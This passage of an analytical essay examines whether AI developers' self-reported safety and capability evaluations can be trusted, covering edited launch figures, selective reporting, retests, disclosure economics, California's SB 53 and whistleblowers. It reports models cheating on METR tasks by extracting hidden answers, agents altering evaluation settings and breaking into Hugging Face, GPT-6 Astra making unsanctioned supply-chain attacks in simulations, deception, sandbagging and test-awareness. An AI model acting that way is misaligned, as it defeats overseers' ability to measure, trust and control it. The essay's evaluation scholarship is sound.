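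Anyone who kept the old version of a published framework can see what changed. A developer can more easily adjust the numerical threshold for an individual test unseen, because a system card may give the threshold and the score together. Readers then have only the developer's word that it chose the threshold first. OpenAI surveyed experts for its coronavirus test, which left it less freedom than picking a figure alone would have, though a later revision of that provisional figure could be reasonable. Thresholds stated in words leave even more room for adjustment, because a developer can keep the wording and change what it counts as, for example, a "well-protected" system.

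### Edited reports

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Some of those numbers changed again the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reconstructed this sequence from web archive copies.

| Published figure | First version, 3 September | Around 5:20 p.m. that day | 4 September |
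|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model states false things as fact, so lower is better. FrontierMath is a test of hard mathematics. Several of the edits made Astra look better or its rival look worse, though some were later reversed. TNW also reports that two of Anthropic's scores on a health test went up.

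OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made corrections so that the figures were its best estimates. That is a fair description of evaluations, but it also means the company had several defensible numbers to choose from. A 2.2-point shift may count as noise, but here it halved the hallucination rate. The doubled ExploitBench score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol, so the company was considering returning to the lower figure. The lower figure is the right one for customers comparing products, though someone asking how dangerous the model could be would want the higher one.

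Astra's reported score on ARC-AGI-3 also changed before publication, from 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.99% in the live post. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% with the adapter at the "max" reasoning setting and 99.9% at "high", two levels lower. Astra ran with the adapter at six settings, and the headline figure matches the best of the six scores.

These edits were to a launch post and mostly concerned general ability. OpenAI and Anthropic corrected their system cards more openly, announcing the changes in the cards themselves. The unannounced changes to the launch post were discovered because an outside archive had kept dated copies, much as outside timestamps had exposed WoSign.

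### Fraud and selection in good faith

A developer commits fraud if it knowingly gives readers a false account, for instance by inventing a score or describing the lowest of ten runs as the only one. Meta faced a similar accusation after it released Llama 4. According to TNW, critics claimed that Meta had published results from an internal version instead of the public one, and Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

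A developer can also select results in good faith, without such a lie. Suppose a team accepts every low, reassuring score but investigates every high, alarming one. After a high score, it looks for faults in the test, finds a real one (complicated tests usually have some), fixes it and runs the test again. Every repair is genuine, but the process stops only when the model passes. If the faults have little effect on the score, the team's chance of publishing a wrong pass grows with each round, just as in the table of repeated runs, because the binomial formula doesn't depend on why the team repeats the test.

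Selection can distort scores even if nobody repeats a test. When many models are tested on the same benchmark, the top score is likely to be partly due to luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect on 14 benchmarks. In seven of them, the leading score needed a correction of more than one percentage point, and in 12 the leader was not clearly separate from at least one other model. A buyer who picks the model with the lowest score for dangerous behaviour has the same problem, because that score is also likely to be partly due to luck.

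Outsiders often disagree about which kind of selection they are looking at. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, described the changes to Astra's launch figures as "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. They also complained that the system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies data for AI training and testing, thought the changes could be innocent, since checkpoints, harnesses and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. TNW reports that he suggested to Fortune that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. That would help with edits, but it would not reveal the runs a developer discarded before publishing anything.

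METR proposed a rule that does not require judging the developer's motive. Evaluators may exclude or repeat runs that failed for trivial reasons, such as a crash or a badly formatted prompt, but they should not use this discretion to lower the total score. If the score is much lower after the repairs, METR counts that as evidence of gaming. The rule makes sense for tests of dangerous abilities because fixing a trivial obstacle should normally help the model. There are exceptions, such as excluding a run that scored high only because the model found the answers in a file. METR presented its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet fully tested. A reviewer also needs the scores from before the repairs to apply the rule, and a developer can withhold them unless it has committed in advance to a test plan that includes them.

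## A date is set, a score is measured

The main objection to comparing a score to the dates in a self-signed certificate is that a score can be false. The issuer makes an expiry date true by setting it. If the clinic signs a certificate that runs to 2036, no fact about the clinic can make that date wrong. A score describes how a model behaves, and a developer that publishes the lowest of ten scores, or tests a weaker checkpoint, has not changed the model it is selling. Anyone with access to that model can run the test again and expose a false score.

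The signature check on the clinic's certificate was certain to pass whether the date was old or new, so the supplier learned nothing about the date from it. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and an outsider runs the same tasks on the same model and it solves 50 or more. If the model truly solves 40% of such tasks, and each is an independent trial, it will solve 50 or more in 2.7% of retests. If it truly solves 50%, and the developer got its 40 by reporting its worst run, it will do so in 54% of retests. The outsider's result is 20 times as likely in the second case, which is strong evidence that the reported 40 was too low. The retest can show what the model tends to score, but not how many runs the developer made.

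WoSign's false start dates are also consistent with the objection. Browsers treated a start date as a record of when WoSign had signed the certificate, and outside timestamps could contradict it. But some numbers in an evaluation report are as arbitrary as an expiry date. If a developer sets its own threshold at 50 tasks, no retest can prove that threshold false.

### What a retest needs

An outsider checking a developer's score needs to test the same version of the model. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint did so in 3 of 10. If the developer had tested the earlier checkpoint and an outsider the newer one, the developer might have appeared to halve its score. Ten attempts per checkpoint are also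 too few for a reliable comparison. Two equally capable checkpoints with nine successes between them would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card reports 1 success in 10 on the same simulation and Yellow reports 3 in 10, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Two scores are comparable only if the safeguards match as well. Before GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a checkpoint close to the launch version and another that refused fewer hacking requests. A test of the launch version shows what a customer could get the model to do, while a test of the other comes closer to showing what it is able to do, so a low score from one does not refute a high score from the other.

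Access to the test items is harder to arrange. If a developer publishes them, they may end up in the training data of later models, but nobody else can repeat the test if they stay secret. METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them on open models only through providers that retain no data. An outsider who cannot get the items has to build a different test of the same ability, which can support or undermine the developer's conclusion but cannot verify the reported score.

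The evaluation itself also takes work, including matching the harness and token budget, either of which can change a score substantially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process for one measurement. METR tunes the set-up on a small group of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger group, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people then have to review suspicious successes, so the process takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not have the capacity to measure every model, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among those it had not covered.

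So the objection holds only for scores that an outsider can retest. If the developer has deleted the checkpoint or will not share the tasks, the score may still be true or false, but the reader cannot retest it and is in much the same position as the supplier with the clinic's new certificate.

### Retests that found higher scores

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic had reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. METR's score was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic reported between the two models. A reader of Anthropic's report could therefore have learned that the new model was slightly better and still badly underestimated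 both.

Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic had done less to draw out the model's abilities, and acknowledged that it might have had a good reason, but complained that it did not explain. Nothing here suggests that Anthropic misreported its run. But the retest showed that 0.21 was a poor guide to what the model could do. To someone worried about danger, that matters more than whether Anthropic reported the score accurately.

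Stein-Perlman also cites a case in which Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, raised the result on one of Meta's sets of hacking tests from 5% to 100%. Meta had reported the 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, not for a model of its own, on its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Meta concluded from the low scores on that benchmark that language models were not yet likely to disrupt hacking or defence against it.

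In each test, a model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input spill past the memory set aside for it. Meta's prompt included the program's source code and required an answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's setup unchanged. They then let the model reason at length and gave it tools for browsing the code, running Python scripts and watching the program as it ran. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1.00 means it solved every test.

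| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, repeated | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exact repeat scored slightly below Meta's 0.05. An outsider who had stopped there would have confirmed the misleading figure. Extra attempts with the old prompt helped a little, but most of the gain came from the tools. Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed to improve substantially before they would make a real difference to security researchers' daily work, so Meta's conclusion may have been about right for 2024, even though its evidence was misleading.

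### Outside tests that agree

More recent comparisons often support the developer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, prints results from outside testers next to its own.

| Tester and test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 15 simulated attack scenarios, share beaten at least once in 16 tries | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Irregular: 11 long attack scenarios, average success rate | 9% | 26% |
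| AISI: expert-level short tasks, share solved at least once in 5 tries | 71.4% ± 19.8 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |
| AISI: 32-step attack on a corporate network | Never completed | 1 of 10 attempts |

GPT-5.5 is ahead in all four rows, though AISI's margins of error on the short tasks overlap. CAISI also found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly.

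Scoring explains part of the gap between OpenAI's 93.3% and AISI's 1 in 10. If a model beats a network in 10% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, so OpenAI would probably record a pass on a network that the model usually failed to beat. The networks also differed in difficulty. The outside results support OpenAI's claim that the new model was better, but they do not verify the 93.3%, because the outside evaluators used different tests.

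In August 2026, OpenAI said only that GPT-6 Astra's early results were so strong that the company "cannot rule out" its Critical level for hacking. By the September release, OpenAI had settled on Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* agreed that the model was a serious risk to real systems. The model succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's single-skill tasks in attacking networks and exploiting software flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and both of OpenAI's routes to Critical require success against hardened systems.

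Stronger support came on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months on the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated a level lower, failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

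Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes out of 12. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of such a streak. More runs would not remove the other reservations, though. AISI tested a pre-release version with its hacking safeguards switched off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The tests are good evidence of what the model can do unguarded, but much weaker evidence of what a customer could do with the public version against a company that is defending itself.

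### Outside tests that disagree

OpenAI and AISI reached opposite rankings on how well Astra stays within its permissions. In the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra stayed within them and GPT-5.6 Sol often did not. Gooding noted with some amusement in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's announcement praised Astra for "respecting task boundaries".

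The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's systems depend on. The institute told the model only to complete a hacking evaluation and used other language models to simulate the computers and people the model dealt with, so no attack was real. The institute also turned off the filters that normally block such activity.

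Both results could be right. AISI looked for a wider range of unauthorised attacks than OpenAI did, and a developer may fix the failure it knows about while a related one gets worse. Models may also act differently in a simulation run by other models than on a real network. Repeating either test would probably give the same result and leave the disagreement unresolved.

### What repetition cannot settle

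Repeating a flawed test usually repeats the flaw. Glazunov and Brand found a flaw in another group of Meta's tests, where a model had to make a program crash. Some of the programs had an unintended weak spot that made them crash very easily. With tools and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76, which fell to 0.55 when the researchers removed the weak spot. Rerunning the original tests would have given about 0.76 again.

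METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 for a similar reason. It fell because people looked at how the model had succeeded. The original count was correct, and repeating the runs would probably have given a similar figure, since the model could have found the same shortcuts again. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide which successes to disallow.

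With GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended almost entirely on that decision. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon, here at a 50% success rate:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
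|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

All three estimates use the same runs. More runs might narrow the intervals, but METR still would not know which estimate to believe, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to complete it without cheating. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

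Even without cheating, an interval can be too wide to expose a false claim. Understanding AI reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". A developer could have claimed either 8 or 50 hours without contradicting METR's result. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show where its abilities ended. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

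A score can also be repeatable but a poor guide to performance on tasks outside the test. METR found that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A second run on the same tasks would therefore produce a similar score, but a run on a different set of two-hour tasks might not.

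Contamination causes the same kind of problem. A model that has seen the answers in training will know them on every run. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and would presumably do so on any number of repeats, but it scored 39% on OpenAI's newer set of flaws. It took new questions to reveal this gap, though memory may not explain all of it, since the new items may also be harder.

### Models that recognise a test

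Apollo found that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% and scored 99.6%. OpenAI's system card reports that it was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any of the tests in that group. However, a model may behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it, which makes Apollo's finding less certain.

Apollo found signs of suspicion in 52% of the samples with that incentive, and they disappeared when it removed the incentive, so the set-up seems to have revealed that it was a test. In some samples, GPT-5.5 even named it as a test of sandbagging or deception. The good score shows how the model behaves when it often suspects a test. Running the same set-up again would produce the same suspicion, so it would not show how the model behaves without that suspicion.

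A model can suspect a test without writing that down, so a low rate of such signs would not show that it rarely suspects one. A model that tries to game a test may also misunderstand it. According to Forkast, in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring in roughly 70% of the samples in which it tried to game the test.

The tester's identity can also affect the results. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported on tests in which they changed only who the model thought it was talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer when they thought the user worked at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the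 user, but newer ones no longer do. If these findings hold, a developer and an outsider could run identical tests and honestly get different results.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to observe models when the models do not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced by having people evaluate random samples of ordinary use, because it does not let auditors anticipate new problems. He has a point, especially about rare dangers. A model might go months without a real opportunity to do something catastrophic, so testers stage one, but the model may learn to recognise staged opportunities.

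### Judgements such as "risk is low"

The most important statements in system cards and risk reports are often judgements, neither set like a date nor measured like a score. When a developer says that a model's risk is low, it relies on scores, but also on assumptions about who might attack, how well the targets are defended and what its tests missed.

| Kind of value | Example | What makes it true | How an outsider can check it |
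|---|---|---|---|
| Set | The certificate expires on 1 March 2036 | The issuer's decision | Compare it with an earlier copy |
| Judged | The risk is low | How dangerous the model really is, which nobody can observe directly | Examine the evidence and dispute the assumptions |
| Measured | The model solves about 40% of these tasks | How the model performs | Test it again |

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains both a measurement and a judgement. METR put the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It also judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to automated AI research and to models escaping control and copying themselves. Another laboratory with the same tasks could repeat the measurement, but to reach the same judgement it would also have to agree that a model at that level is not yet dangerous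 in those ways, and that nothing important had changed in how OpenAI built or trained it.

A judgement can also stand when the measurement behind it is rejected. METR rejected all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider who reruns METR's test is not checking the main evidence for it. Likewise, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's rating of one risk as very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

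Outsiders can hardly dispute a judgement if the developer never explains how it got from the scores to the conclusion. This was Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the 2025 reports. OpenAI said that its models could not solve enough professional-level capture-the-flag tasks to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its mind, so a retest that got 70%, or even 85%, would not have contradicted its judgement.

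A developer can reissue a judgement as easily as the clinic can renew its certificate, and can change "very low" to "low", or the reverse, without testing anything. But new evidence can count against a judgement, but not against an expiry date. If OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical, the Zero Energy results would have put the company under pressure to explain its rating, even though they came from a different test and could not have proved the rating wrong.

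Developers could limit their own discretion by deciding beforehand which results would count as crossing a threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set this as a long-term goal in 2024, with a group of tests for each threshold. The developer would set a number in advance and others could measure the score, so less would depend on judgement. Somebody would still have to judge whether those were the right tests, and AISI thought the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

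## What a developer's own statement is worth as evidence

Most readers of a system card cannot rerun its tests, so they have to decide how far to believe the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", partly because public reports seldom show whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. A developer's statement about its own model still has some value as evidence, unless developers report unsafe models as passing just as often as safe ones.

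### What a reported pass adds

Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 70% chance of being safe, meaning that a thorough test would put it below the developer's threshold. Suppose also that developers report 95% of safe models as passing. If f is the false-pass rate, the share of unsafe models that developers also report as passing, then by Bayes' rule

P(safe | pass) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × f)

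Suppose 700 of 1,000 models are safe, and 665 of those pass a safety evaluation. If 80% of the 300 unsafe models also pass, that adds 240 passes, so 665 of the 905 passes are correct, and a reported pass raises the reader's belief that a model is safe from 70% to about 73%. If only 10% of the unsafe models pass, that adds 30 passes, and a reported pass raises the reader's belief to about 96%.

| Unsafe models reported as passing | Chance that a model is safe after a reported pass | Chance that a model is unsafe after a reported failure |
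|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 73% | 63% |
| 50% | 82% | 81% |
| 30% | 88% | 86% |
| 10% | 96% | 89% |

The report changes nothing in the top row but has some value in every other row. The last column shows that a reported failure deserves attention even from a developer with an 80% false-pass rate, because that developer would rarely report a failure for a safe model.

The false-pass rate for AI developers is unknown, since measuring it would take a set of models already known to be unsafe. It has two parts, selective reporting and tests that miss unsafe models, which have different remedies. Suppose one developer in five would publish a pass whatever its tests found, by selecting results. The other four are honest, but their tests miss 10% of unsafe models. The overall false-pass rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, and a reported pass raises the reader's belief that a model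 is safe to about 89%.

If the fifth developer became honest too, the figure would rise to 96%. But if honest developers put so little effort into elicitation that they missed 40% of unsafe models, the figure would be only about 85% even if nobody lied. Fines and whistleblowers mainly reduce lying and do much less to fix a weak test that the developer believes in.

### Results that cost the developer something

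OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch after internal tests. It confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The decision looks expensive because, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

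A developer that passed every model regardless of the results would not have cancelled this release. In the example above, a reader who learned of such a cancellation could rule out that the company was among the one in five that are dishonest. Its next reported pass would then have a 96% chance of being correct, instead of 89%.

The cancellation should raise confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety less than it might seem. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it earlier that day. A model that deceives people and oversteps its instructions is also a bad product, so the company had commercial reasons to hold it back. Cancelling a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon would be stronger evidence, since most customers would never notice that fault. A company that is strict about deception may still be lenient about other risks.

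OpenAI has also published accounts of its agents misbehaving. Its account of agents changing evaluation settings in July 2026 is better evidence of candour than its account of agents breaking into Hugging Face, because OpenAI might have been able to keep the settings changes to itself, while Hugging Face could have made the break-in public. But a reader can't tell from the published cases how many other incidents OpenAI left unpublished.

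A developer's admission deserves extra belief only to the extent that the developer would have preferred not to make it. Some results sound bad for a developer but aren't. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity commits the company to stronger safeguards, but it also shows security companies that the model is very good at hacking.

### When silence is bad news

A developer may say nothing if publishing bad results would hurt it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing.

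Suppose five developers have each tested a model for hacking ability, with scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, where lower is safer. Each can publish its true score or stay silent. An insurer knows the five scores but not which developer got which, so it assumes any silent developer has the average score of the silent group.

1. If all five are silent, the insurer assumes 30 for each. The developers with 10 and 20 do better by publishing.
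2. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 30 publishes.
3. The average of the remaining two is 45, so the developer with 40 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 50 is left, and the insurer can work out its score from its silence.

The argument needs several assumptions, and most of them fail for AI evaluations.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot publish false scores | Partly. Retests and penalties discourage lies, but a developer can publish the most favourable of several real scores |
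| Readers know that each developer has a score | Often not. Developers have no common list of tests |
| Publishing costs nothing | No. Details of a weapons test could help an attacker, for example |
| Developers want every reader to see a low score | No. A high hacking score may worry an insurer and attract a customer |
| Readers are fully suspicious of silence | Doubtful |

Uncertainty about whether a test took place does particular damage, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that any given developer never ran the test, and that the five scores are equally likely for those that did. If developers with scores of 40 or 50 keep quiet, the average for silent developers, including the untested ones, is

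(0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 50) / 0.7 ≈ 34

A developer with 30 still publishes, because 30 is better than 34. But developers with 40 and 50 both look safer if they stay silent, and the insurer cannot distinguish them from a developer that never ran the test.

Experiments also cast doubt on the last assumption. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had some participants decide whether to reveal a number and others guess any number that stayed hidden. Participants with bad numbers often hid them, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers.

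An AI developer's silence about a test result is therefore weak evidence in general. It is stronger evidence when the developer has published results from the same test for its earlier models, or when rivals routinely publish theirs, because the reader then has some reason to think a score exists.

### Penalties for false statements

Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers cannot lie, and the law can bring developers closer to that condition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, bars a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the ban also covers what a company says about following its own safety framework.

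The ban is narrow. The bill's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A false score on a test of bioweapons knowledge could therefore break the rule, but a false hallucination rate in a launch post probably would not.

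A large developer that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators weakened an earlier version of the bill by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million and exempting statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption makes sense, since companies would otherwise risk a fine for every honest mistake, but it also means that the law does little about a team that selects its results in good faith.

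If a false statement has a 10% chance of being exposed, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. That seems unlikely to deter a leading developer with a major launch at stake. Exposure itself may cost the developer more than the fine if customers leave or investors sue.

The ban may also make developers say less. One objection in the discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* is that companies are safest not talking about catastrophic risk at all. The Act limits this by requiring large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose any role that outside evaluators played. But developers can still choose vague wording, and they send summaries of their assessments of models used only inside the company to a state office in confidence.

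How much the rule lowers the false-pass rate depends on whether anyone checks developers' statements. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

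#### Statements to investors

People who buy shares that a company offers to the US public can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration document contains a materially false statement or an omission that makes it misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Damages depend on how much the investors lost and can far exceed $1 million.

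Courts treat companies' statements of opinion more leniently than their statements of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. If a developer wrote "our model solved 40 of the 100 tasks", that would be a statement of fact, while "the risk is low" is an opinion. If the developer left out another run in which the model solved 58 tasks, investors might argue that the opinion was misleading.

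Companies fill these documents with warnings to protect themselves. A general warning that AI could cause serious harm is true, but an investor learns nothing about a company's tests from it if the company would print it whether the tests went well or badly.

### Insiders who can speak

A developer's employees can expose a false pass that no outsider could detect. If ten people know that a published score is invented, and each independently has a 10% chance of saying so publicly, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If only two people know, it is 19%. In practice, colleagues influence each other and may all have shares in the company, so the chance could be much lower.

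David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He had worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic explaining his decision, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought was no longer safe as models became more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to adopt the layers of backup and slow, careful planning of nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

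OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

In the passages the press quoted, Robinson criticised OpenAI's speed and lack of care but did not accuse it of publishing false results. He called his former colleagues smart and hardworking and said they "try to make good choices". Few people knew more about those reports, and someone leaving in protest would have had reason to mention invented scores. His account is therefore evidence against outright lying, but only mild evidence, because he may not have seen every discarded run and departing employees often have confidentiality duties.

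Robinson's complaint is relevant to the other part of the false-pass rate, because a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", as he put it, has less time to elicit a model's full abilities or look into odd results. A reader who believes him should think OpenAI is less likely to make up its results and more likely to miss things.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees who speak up. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that the law bans retaliation against employees and contractors who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels. But according to the California State Assembly's analysis, a late change to the bill removed contractors from that protection. The difference matters because a developer may hire contractors to do some of its testing.

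### A security score of 104

The US Department of Defense has relied on contractors to assess their own cybersecurity. They score themselves against 110 security controls published by NIST. Each contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five points for most of the controls it lacks, down to a minimum of −203.

In January 2021, MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, a difference of 246 points on a 313-point scale. MORSECORP admitted both facts in a settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* notes that the company had put only 22% of the controls in place when the consultant assessed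 it.

The assessments took place 18 months apart, so they did not measure exactly the same thing. But MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time between January 2018 and February 2023. The admitted facts do not include how it arrived at 104, so we cannot tell from them whether the original score was a lie or a very bad mistake.

The correction took almost another year:

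| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| July 2022 | The consultant tells the company that the score is −142 |
| January 2023 | The company's own head of security files a lawsuit |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP corrects its score |
| March 2025 | The Justice Department announces a $4.6 million settlement |

The consultant worked for MORSECORP and reported to it. The company knew about the lower score for 11 months while the government's database still showed 104. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after an outside assessment came out lower.

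An insider and a legal penalty both contributed to the outcome. The head of security, Kevin Berich, sued under the False Claims Act, as Foley & Lardner (2025) report. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over suspected false claims for public money, and gives them a share of what the government recovers. Berich's share was $851,000, or 18.5%. SB 53 has no equivalent, since only the Attorney General can sue for its fines. The settlement was more than four times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation, although it covered several failings over several years.

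The MORSECORP case shows how wrong a self-assessed score can be, but one case cannot establish how often such scores are wrong. It became public because it had gone badly, and a Justice Department press release would not have covered contractors who scored themselves accurately.
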